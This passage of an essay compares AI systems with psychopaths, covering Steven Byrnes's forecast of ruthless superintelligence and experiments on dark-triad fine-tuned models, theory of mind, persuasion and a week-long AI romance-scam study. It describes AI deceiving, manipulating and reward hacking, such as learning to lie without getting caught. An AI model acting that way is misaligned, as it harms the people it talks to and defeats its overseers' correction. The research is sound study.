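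Showing that something is possible isn't enough to predict that AI systems will do it. They would also have to resemble psychopaths in whatever gives psychopaths their motives and their knowledge of people, and lacking feelings isn't enough to produce either. A pocket calculator lacks feelings too, but it has no motives or knowledge of people.

### Why an AI might be ruthless

The most detailed forecast is *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, by the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2026). He argues that artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI far more capable than people, will by default lie, cheat and steal whenever this serves its goals. His argument starts from the question of how a machine could do something as difficult as building up a company on its own, not from research on psychopaths. Acting at random wouldn't work, so something must lead the machine to effective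 actions, and Byrnes thinks only two methods can do this in practice.

One way to build an AI is to give it an objective and have it search for whatever actions achieve it. In reinforcement learning, for example, a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward and learns to do what scores well. Byrnes says that people who have built such programs know they are ruthless unless the programmers take special care. A system rewarded for making people happy might drug them, and one penalised for lying might learn only to avoid getting caught.

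The other method is imitation. Language models, the systems behind chatbots, first learn to predict the next word in an enormous amount of human writing. Byrnes thinks that they get nearly all their abilities this way, and that they aren't ruthless because most of the people they imitate aren't. But he also thinks that imitation can't take a machine arbitrarily far beyond what humans already know. He therefore expects developers to either replace language models with goal-seeking systems or make the models much more goal-seeking, and he expects ruthlessness in both cases. He told Liron, host of the podcast *Doom Debates*, that if he had to put a number on the probability of doom, he would say 90%.

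Imitation is an imperfect safeguard even by his account, because human writing includes plenty of psychopaths. According to Crable, the psychology researcher Roshni Lulla has found it easy to make chatbots adopt psychopathic personalities.

Readers of Byrnes's essay disputed most of its steps. Several pointed out that humans also pursue goals, yet most humans aren't sociopaths. Byrnes agrees, and studies human social instincts to find out how the brain keeps most people from being sociopaths. He claims that nobody yet knows how to do the same for a machine, so it won't happen by default.

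Another commenter thought that developers could probably keep a language model decent by continuing to train its character as it became more goal-seeking. Byrnes replied by imagining millions of language models shut in a sealed box for the equivalent of thousands of years, where they have to invent new sciences as humanity did. He thinks they would have to choose which new ideas to keep based on whether those ideas achieve some objective, and that over the centuries this objective would displace whatever the models had learned from us. The commenter answered that character training could continue throughout, and that people often interpret new experiences in light of values they already hold. Byrnes's thought experiment is a good reason not to assume that decency would survive by itself, but it doesn't show that training couldn't preserve it.

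One commenter argued that a person who pretended to care about his friends, and exploited them whenever he could get away with it, would end up with few friends, because people are good at reading each other. The commenter concluded that evolution favoured people who really cared, and that developers could select for the same thing in AI, with the advantage that they can inspect the system and run experiments on it. Byrnes answered that a sufficiently clever schemer can notice whatever works for caring people and do it too. He doesn't think pretending is intellectually difficult, since we easily switch between discussing the characters in a television series and discussing the actors.

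But the schemer has to see what works, which the property developer failed to do when he offered Ruth a free flat. If understanding people's values depended on caring about them, a ruthless AI would miss some of the moves that caring people make, much as McDowell would expect an outsider who never tried to make sense of a community to misapply its moral words. So Byrnes can't just assume that knowing and caring are separate, and his forecast about what AI will want depends on a forecast about what it will know.

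### Learning about feelings from text

According to simulation theory, people work out what others feel partly by using their own emotions. To judge how Ruth would feel about moving to a nursing home, you imagine moving there yourself, notice your dismay and infer that she would feel something similar. If the theory is right, someone who lacks an emotion should have trouble recognising it in others.

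Nerantzi cites two findings that fit this view. In one study, psychopathic people tolerated more pain than others, and this was associated with indifference to other people's pain. Another study suggests that their lack of empathy may come from alexithymia, a difficulty in identifying one's own emotions. Neither shows that someone who lacks a feeling also lacks knowledge, because a person can know all about a pain and still be indifferent to it.

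A more revealing case is the patient known as S.M., whose amygdala, a part of the brain involved in fear, had been destroyed on both sides by disease. She rarely felt afraid, and she was bad at recognising fear in photographs of faces. This looked like strong support for simulation theory until 2005, when Adolphs and colleagues discovered that she wasn't looking at the eyes, where fear shows most clearly. When they told her to look there, she recognised fear normally. Her condition had apparently stopped her from looking at the eyes unprompted, but she could still interpret what she saw.

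An AI system without emotions can't simulate other people's feelings in this way. (It isn't certain that AI systems lack emotions. Anthropic's Chris Olah says his team keeps finding internal states in AI models that work somewhat like them.) But such a system can still learn from what people have written about their feelings. Jack Henry Abbott, a diagnosed psychopath whom Nerantzi quotes, wrote from prison that he knew a whole range of emotions only through words, reading and his "immature imagination". Nerantzi takes this as parroting without real understanding, but Abbott thought he knew what the emotions were, because he could imagine having them.

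A language model's training includes far more writing than Abbott could have read. Much of it describes what people gave up to escape a feeling, or whom they never forgave for causing it. This is good evidence about what people value for its own sake and how they rank it (level 3). A system that has never been afraid may even avoid one kind of mistake, because it can't judge other people's fear by its own. The sex offender whom Cardinale and Marsh quote judged his victims' fear that way, and he didn't find his own fear unpleasant.

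An AI system trained on text also learns less selectively than the con man, who ignored Ruth's story about her uncle because there was no money in it. A program learning to predict every word of such a story has to predict the part about the uncle too. So for values that people write about at length, such a system is more likely than a psychopath to know what they are. A system trained mainly by rewards would have less of this advantage, because it learns whatever raises its score and may score well without learning about details like the uncle.

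Byrnes suspects that there is a limit to what imitation can teach. He thinks a model trained on the diaries of a thousand people learning a branch of mathematics would pick up the mathematics and the usual misconceptions, but not how to make sense of a field that nobody has invented yet. Several readers doubted this. If he is right, models might have a similar limit with values. A model could work out why Ruth would hate the employer's offer to pay for Daniel's training, because many people have written about gifts with strings attached. It could still be wrong about an arrangement that nobody has ever lived with, though her friends might be wrong about it too.

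### Hunger, pride and fear

A psychopath has one large advantage over any machine because he is human. He has been hungry, tired, flattered and humiliated, so he doesn't need to study people to learn that they dislike being laughed at. He may even understand Ruth's independence better than some of her kinder friends do. A man who can't bear taking orders will see at once why she would refuse a contract that gave an employer ten years of control over her grandson.

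An AI system can't start from experiences like these. Nerantzi holds that only someone who has felt pain can understand what it means to harm another person. If so, an AI that can't feel pain could never fully reach level 4 for values that depend on suffering. Her claim is plausible if it means knowing what pain is like, but a system may not need that knowledge to predict what people will do to avoid pain or what they will think of someone who inflicts it.

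The bigger practical difficulty is that people leave out what they expect others to know. Ruth might mention in a letter that she had refused a lift in the rain without explaining why, because her friend would recognise the feeling. A human reader, even a con artist, can fill in the reason from his own pride, but a system trained on text has to find it in the writing of people who did explain themselves.

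This makes AI less likely than psychopaths to know people's values, mostly at level 4. The con man's advantage is uneven, though. Like Ruth, he feels pride and fear, but he has never been a 63-year-old widow, so he depends as much as a machine does on other people's accounts of what that is like.

Crable adds that human sociopaths at least fear repercussions for themselves, whereas an AI that feels nothing has no pain or death to fear. This difference affects what might restrain an AI much more than what it knows. Damasio's idea of giving AI a kind of health to protect would give it something to lose, but keeping a few internal variables in balance is very different from having been humiliated.

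### Impatience and punishment

Psychopathy usually also includes impulsiveness, and psychopathic people can be slow to learn from punishment. In 2004, Blair and colleagues tested this kind of learning with a game. Eight numbers appeared on a screen, ten times each, and participants chose whether to press the space bar. Pressing won points for four of the numbers and lost points for the other four, with amounts from 1 to 2,000. The psychopathic participants learned to press for the winning numbers about as well as everyone else. But they pressed for the losing numbers more often, and large losses deterred them no more than small ones did.

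They may have had trouble learning from losses, or they may not have minded losing points. Either would be a handicap in dealing with people, who punish a clumsy approach by getting angry or going quiet. A con man with either problem might lose Ruth by talking too long about nursing homes, then make the same mistake with the next widow.

Ordinary reinforcement learning doesn't have this weakness, because a loss is just a lower score than a win and the program adjusts to both. The program also doesn't get bored during conversations that last for weeks. An AI system should therefore learn more from its mistakes with people than a typical psychopathic prisoner would, at least about which appeals work (level 2). Nerantzi's patient, well-organised psychopath may not have the prisoner's weakness, so the AI's advantage over him is probably small.

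Drawing on the laboratory findings, some AI safety writers recommend that developers build AI systems that learn reliably from punishment and automatically predict how each action would affect other people, with no way to skip this step. The advice about prediction rests on Drayton's dots experiment, which may have measured attention more than mind-reading. It also leaves open the most important question, which is how much weight the system should give to people's feelings once it has predicted them. A con man who constantly thought about how Ruth would feel might just be better at conning her. Learning from punishment could backfire too if, as Byrnes fears, a system penalised for lying learned to lie more carefully.

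### One victim or millions

A con man needs to understand only his targets, and only until they pay, while an AI system may deal with millions of people, some of them for years. Suppose that one conversation in a thousand depends on something that a listener with only level 2 knowledge would get wrong, such as Daniel's wish to give up his course for a fishing boat. A con man who talks to Ruth once a day for a month has about a 3% chance of meeting such a case. A system that has a million conversations a day will meet about a thousand of them daily.

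It therefore has many more chances to detect that its knowledge is too shallow, and more evidence for improving it. Ruth's horror of owing anything may be new to the con man, but a system with millions of users will have encountered many people like her. Long relationships also help, because when people's circumstances change, the system can detect which of their habits depended on the old ones. This makes level 3, and perhaps level 4, more likely in AI than in psychopaths.

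But someone has to care enough about the mistakes to correct them. A thousand failures in a million conversations is a failure rate of 0.1%, and a company that earns money from each sale might not bother. Herley's scammer fails with nearly everyone he writes to and still makes a profit. A company whose system managed pensioners' savings would have a stronger reason to look into the failures, especially if some customers sued.

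A very powerful system might need less understanding of people's values, because it could get what it wanted without their agreement. In Byrnes's example, a machine drugs people to make them happy. It would need to know some chemistry, but not what those people had hoped to be happy about. Until a system had that kind of power, it would have to persuade people, and knowing what they valued would help.

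## What have experiments with language models shown?

Roshni Lulla found it easy to give chatbots psychopathic personalities and has compared such chatbots with people who have dark-triad traits. Other researchers have tested what language models can infer about people, and whether models need that knowledge to influence people.

### Training a model to answer like a Machiavellian

In *"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment*, Lulla, Collins and colleagues (2026) first studied 318 people, who filled in questionnaires about dark-triad traits and empathy, judged moral dilemmas and played games in which they could take risks or lie for a larger payoff. The empathy questionnaire covered cognitive empathy, affective resonance (sympathy and concern) and affective dissonance (reacting the wrong way to other people's feelings, for example by enjoying their pain). A lower dissonance score means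 more of this enjoyment.

People with darker personalities scored worse on the emotional measures. Cognitive empathy was linked mainly to narcissism, and even that link is doubtful, because the statistical model predicted narcissism slightly less accurately than guessing the average score for everyone.

Lulla and colleagues call affective dissonance the central deficit connecting the three dark-triad traits, and say this replicates an earlier study. Their own results are less clear. When they mapped the connections among the traits and the three kinds of empathy, affective resonance had the strongest connections overall (1.21), followed by psychopathy (1.07) and affective dissonance (1.00). But dissonance best predicted a person's total dark-triad score.

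The researchers then trained variants of seven language models from OpenAI, Google and Meta. They gave each model statements from personality questionnaires, together with the most extreme answers. The Machiavellian variants learned from only 36 statements, and "strongly agreed", for instance, that it is wise to flatter important people. Afterwards, the variants rated themselves from 1 to 5 on the same empathy questionnaire that the people had filled in:

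| | Before training | Machiavellian | Psychopathic | Narcissistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affective dissonance (low is worse) | 4.64 | 2.39 | 2.89 | 3.17 |
| Cognitive empathy | 3.62 | 3.63 | 3.84 | 4.16 |

The training also changed the models' answers to moral dilemmas. In some dilemmas, the harmful act is wrong by any common standard because it breaks a moral rule without enough benefit to justify it. The original models endorsed 22% of these acts, and the Machiavellian variants endorsed 54%.

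The models rated their own empathy, and their answers resemble the popular picture of a psychopath, who understands people without feeling for them. A score of 3.63 means that a model claimed to understand people about as well as before, but nobody checked whether it did. Even in humans, such ratings are almost unrelated to performance on tests. The narcissistic variants may have scored higher because they were trained to "strongly disagree" that people are sometimes hard to understand. The researchers also gave the models a standing instruction to emulate the traits they had learned, so the results describe a character the models played rather than their skill at reading minds.

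The experiments show that the models knew a good deal about the manipulative character. Thirty-six answers are far too few to teach a model how such a person would judge moral dilemmas, so the models must have learned most of this earlier, by predicting human writing. This is level 1 knowledge about a type of person, and the models didn't acquire it to manipulate anyone.

### Keeping track of beliefs

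Theory-of-mind tests have right and wrong answers, so they measure skill better than self-ratings do. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), researchers first regarded theory of mind in language models as a by-product of learning language, but others soon disputed the strong form of this claim. One program searches for difficult stories about who believes what, and GPT-4o scored only slightly better than chance on the stories it found. Training models on such stories raised their accuracy by about 27 percentage points, so they could learn the skill better when it was an explicit goal of training.

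Newer models still perform unevenly. *CogToM* (Tong, Yue and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 models, including GPT-5.1, on 46 kinds of tasks and found large differences in performance between them. *Beyond Belief Nesting* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2026) concentrated on beliefs about beliefs. For example, the con man might need to know that Ruth thinks her daughter thinks the savings are still in the bank. This is a second-order belief, and each further "thinks" adds an order.

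Many older tests made such questions too easy. If Ruth and her daughter watched the same transfer together, anyone who knows where the money went can answer correctly without working out what each of them believes. You et al. wrote questions that can't be answered this way. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol answered 92% of the first-order questions correctly, but only 62% of the second-order and 32.5% of the fourth-order ones. People scored about 9% on the fourth- and fifth-order questions combined, though they weren't allowed to reread the stories.

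Much of the difficulty seems to be bookkeeping. When GPT-6 Sol only had to write down who had seen what, and an ordinary program looked up the answer, accuracy on fifth-order questions rose to 90%. Such questions also matter less for fraud, which rarely involves five people's beliefs about one another.

A manipulator has to influence people's beliefs as well as track them. In *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026) had models move objects and send characters in and out of rooms until the characters held particular true or false beliefs. GPT-5 succeeded in about 80% of the tasks and was the only one of six models to beat the human participants, although its results varied more with the setting of the story.

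All the models did better at producing true beliefs than false ones. Slater and colleagues consider this a positive sign for AI safety, but it is weak evidence of good intentions. Producing a false belief is harder because the model has to keep the character from seeing the truth, and the human participants also did worse at it.

None of these tests involves values. A con man who knows what Ruth believes about her savings can better predict what she will do (level 1), and perhaps choose a lie she will accept (level 2), but he doesn't learn from her beliefs what she wants the savings for.

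### Predicting one person's answers

Digital twins come closer to testing knowledge of an individual. A researcher gives a language model a real person's answers to hundreds of questions, then asks it to predict the person's answers to others. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) describes one such data set, from 2,058 Americans who answered questions about their personality, economic preferences and many other topics.

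*When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) reports that digital twins based on these data predicted people's answers with 71.7% accuracy. People gave the same answer on a second occasion about 82% of the time, so the twins were about 88% as accurate as the people themselves. But the twins reproduced only about half of the behavioural effects that researchers checked.

A model can also score well by predicting what most people would do. If 70% of people in Ruth's position would accept a lift in the rain, a model that predicts everyone will accept will be right 70% of the time, even though it is wrong about Ruth, who would refuse. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) reports this problem in research where models estimated people's personality traits from their writing. The models' average errors were often low, but many of their estimates stayed close to what one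 would expect of anyone. GPT-4 showed the clearest signs of distinguishing between individuals, but only for some traits.

The twins have level 1 knowledge and probably some of level 3, since the questions are new and some concern preferences. To establish level 3, researchers would have to include choices between things the person cares about, and separately score the questions on which the person differs from most others. A twin given Ruth's answers might identify independence as something she values highly and still predict that she would refuse to help Daniel go fishing.

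Nearly all the models' knowledge in these studies comes from learning to predict people. Centaur is an especially clear case. Its developers further trained a language model on ten million choices that more than 60,000 people had made in psychology experiments. The training did not reward Centaur for influencing any of those people.

### Persuading people without asking what they value

In *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026) designed a game in which a persuader needs to know the values of another player, the target. The two discuss three proposals, each affecting three things, such as the safety of AI, the speed of its development and public trust in it. The persuader wants the target to choose proposal A. The target knows only some of the effects and starts out preferring C, but would choose B if she knew them all. To get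 her to choose A, the persuader has to reveal the right two facts and withhold others. The right facts depend on what she already knows and which effects she likes.

In some games, the persuader could see the target's knowledge and values. In others, he had to find them out by asking. In the first experiment, the target was a program that changed its choice only when the facts justified it and never volunteered information. The later experiments used human targets, first with values that the researchers assigned and then with their own. Moore and colleagues compared human persuaders with o3, an OpenAI model from April 2025:

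| Target | Persuader | Success when values were hidden | Success when values were shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program | o3 | 6% | 65% |
| Program | People | 29% | 22% |
| People with assigned values | o3 | 51% | 66% |
| People with assigned values | People | 34% | 35% |
| People with their own values | o3 | 43% | 94% |
| People with their own values | People | 37% | 54% |

When trying to persuade a program, o3 could use the program's values but was very bad at discovering them. It asked fewer questions than the human persuaders and revealed about twice as many facts. When the targets were people with assigned values, o3 asked about what they knew or wanted less than once every two games, but still persuaded half of them.

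This is good evidence against the claim that influencing people requires finding out what they value. It is weaker evidence about exploiting them, because the human targets almost never chose an option that was worse for them than the program's choice would have been. Some volunteered what they cared about, and others may have gone along with the persuader when they lost nothing by it. The experiments with people were also small. The 94% comes from only 18 games, left after the researchers excluded many others in which the target's first choice didn't match her stated values.

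When the researchers supplied a target's values, o3 could apply a simple version of level 3 knowledge. It didn't do this without that help, and its success with people requires only level 2. Nobody had trained o3 for this game, so as far as the experiment shows, it was relying on its general training. *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* (2025) reports the same weakness in an earlier model, o1-preview.

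Newer models may be better at finding things out, but GPT-5.4 showed a similar gap in a game of hide-and-seek. *Beyond Successful Play* (Xie, Zhao and Wilson, 2026) tested it against computer opponents whose beliefs the researchers could read exactly. Told what the opponent believed, the model chose the best move 96% of the time, compared with 67% when it had only the record of earlier rounds. Its own estimates of the opponent's beliefs were less accurate than answering "50%" every time.

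Xie and colleagues also tested a model that had learned the game through rewards, so its knowledge did serve a goal. In 50-round matches, it finished more than 30 points ahead of an opponent that repeated winning moves and changed losing ones. It barely broke even against an opponent that modelled other players' learning, and it lost to GPT-5.4. It had learned enough to beat a predictable opponent, which is level 1.

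### More facts or better tailoring?

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of AI persuasion. In it, 76,977 British adults each discussed political issues with one of 19 language models and rated their agreement with a political statement on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation.

Sometimes the researchers gave the model information about the participant, which could include their opinion and reasons for it, age, gender and political leanings. Tailoring to this information moved people only 0.43 points further on average. Telling the model to concentrate on facts and evidence had a much larger effect, moving people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when it was told only to be as persuasive as possible.

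Another strategy was moral reframing, which means presenting a position in terms of the listener's own moral values. It did worse than the basic instruction, though it should have worked well if persuasion depended on understanding values. The models may have misidentified the listeners' values, or they may have included appeals to values where they could have given facts.

The models' factual claims didn't have to be true to persuade people. With the most persuasive combination of methods, about 30% of the claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average. The inaccuracy seems to have been a side effect of the methods, because telling a model to make things up didn't make it more persuasive.

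Hackenburg and colleagues also trained a separate model on more than 56,000 conversations to predict how much each reply would change someone's mind. At every turn, a chatbot wrote at least a dozen possible replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This increased persuasiveness by 2.3 points for the open models that the researchers had trained for conversation. The separate model's knowledge is a pure case of level 2, because it was trained only to predict which replies change people's minds.

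The model may have learned more than to favor replies with more facts. The chosen replies contained only about 1.15 more factual claims per conversation. When the researchers compared strategies, each extra claim went with a gain of about 0.3 points, so the extra claims would account for roughly 0.35 of the 2.3 points. This estimate is rough, but it suggests that other features that make a reply persuasive could account for much of the gain. The model may have picked up on those features without anyone being able to name them.

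Another experiment at first seemed to show a large benefit from tailoring. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, had 900 people debate either GPT-4 or another person. Some opponents received six facts about the participant, such as age, education and political affiliation. The odds that participants came to agree more with their opponent were 81% higher when they debated GPT-4 with these facts than when they debated a human without them. Human opponents who received the facts were no more persuasive than those who didn't.

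The original article also reported that GPT-4 was significantly more persuasive with the facts than without them, but this result came from a calculation error. The *Author Correction* (2026) reports that the difference isn't statistically significant (*P* = 0.07). Tailoring may still have helped, since the estimated benefit was large, but the experiment was too small to establish this.

*Personalized to Persuade* (2026) describes the research on tailoring as conflicting, perhaps because experimenters personalise messages in such different ways. Most have given the model very little information about the person it is addressing. Ruth's age, education and politics, for example, wouldn't reveal that she hates being in debt to people. Chatbots that store memories of their users could have much more information. They can also learn about users from the conversation itself, and even the "untailored"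 models in these experiments could do that.

Averages over thousands of people also don't show the cases in which understanding a person's values would matter most. A political campaign can be satisfied with moving a million voters by ten points each, but the property developer who needs Ruth's house has to persuade her in particular, and more facts about the free flat won't persuade her.

### A week of texting

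The romance-baiting experiment was closer to real fraud, because the AI had to build a relationship before asking for anything. Gressel and colleagues told 22 volunteers that they would exchange messages with two people for a week, but one was an AI agent. It ran mainly on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and imitated human texting with delays and small typing errors. Both partners followed a plan based on scammers' handbooks. On the last day, each asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. Ten volunteers installed it when the AI asked, and four when the human asked.

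The volunteers sent the AI 70% to 80% of their messages, and some described it as a good listener. One said it made him feel heard and understood. It had this effect without knowing him especially well, since it worked from daily summaries and the last 20 messages. When it forgot a volunteer's name, an apology for being forgetful was enough.

This is level 2 knowledge again. The model had learned from human writing how an attentive friend sounds, and the researchers' instructions gave it a goal to use that knowledge for. The human partners were university staff with six hours of training, who had less experience than real scammers and much less to lose, so the experiment doesn't show that AI outperforms professionals. The two partners also recommended different apps. Installing an app is a small favour compared with handing over savings.

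Real scammers already use language models. Gressel and colleagues asked 34 insiders about AI, and all of them said they used ChatGPT in their daily work. They routinely used such tools to translate messages, improve their tone and draft replies based on the conversation so far.

### Can training add what psychopaths lack?

If a system can influence people without caring about them, one response is to try to make it care. *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap* (2024) describes an attempt inspired by empathy. The researchers wrote pairs of prompts that differed in whether they referred to the model or to somebody else. A pair might be "You want to keep your savings" and "Ruth wants to keep her savings". They recorded the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally, for each prompt and measured the difference:

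*D* = (1/*n*) × Σ(*aᵢ* − *bᵢ*)²

Here *a* stands for the activations about the model itself, *b* for those about the other person, and *n* for the number of each. If the activations are 2 and 5 for one prompt and 4 and 5 for the other, then *D* = (4 + 0)/2 = 2. Training reduces *D*, so the model represents itself and others more similarly. When the researchers then gave the models a situation in which they could deceive someone, the models gave deceptive answers much less often.

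This doesn't show that the models cared about anyone. To deceive someone, a model has to keep what it knows separate from what that person knows. Training that blurred the two could make the model more honest by making it worse at theory of mind. A convincing test would therefore also have to show that the model could still follow other people's false beliefs.

Too much overlap could also make a well-meaning system misjudge people. The developer thought Ruth would be delighted with a free flat for life, partly because he would have been. A system that assumed her wants matched its own would make the same mistake whenever they differed. Overlap might make the system behave better, but it adds nothing to what the system knows at any of the four levels.

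Lulla and colleagues took a simpler approach, training other variants on the same questionnaires with the opposite answers. Their average dark-triad score fell from 2.73 to 1.89. Again, the scores reflect only the models' answers about themselves. The result also suggests that somebody else with access to a model's training could use a few dozen answers to replace whatever character a developer had given it in this way.
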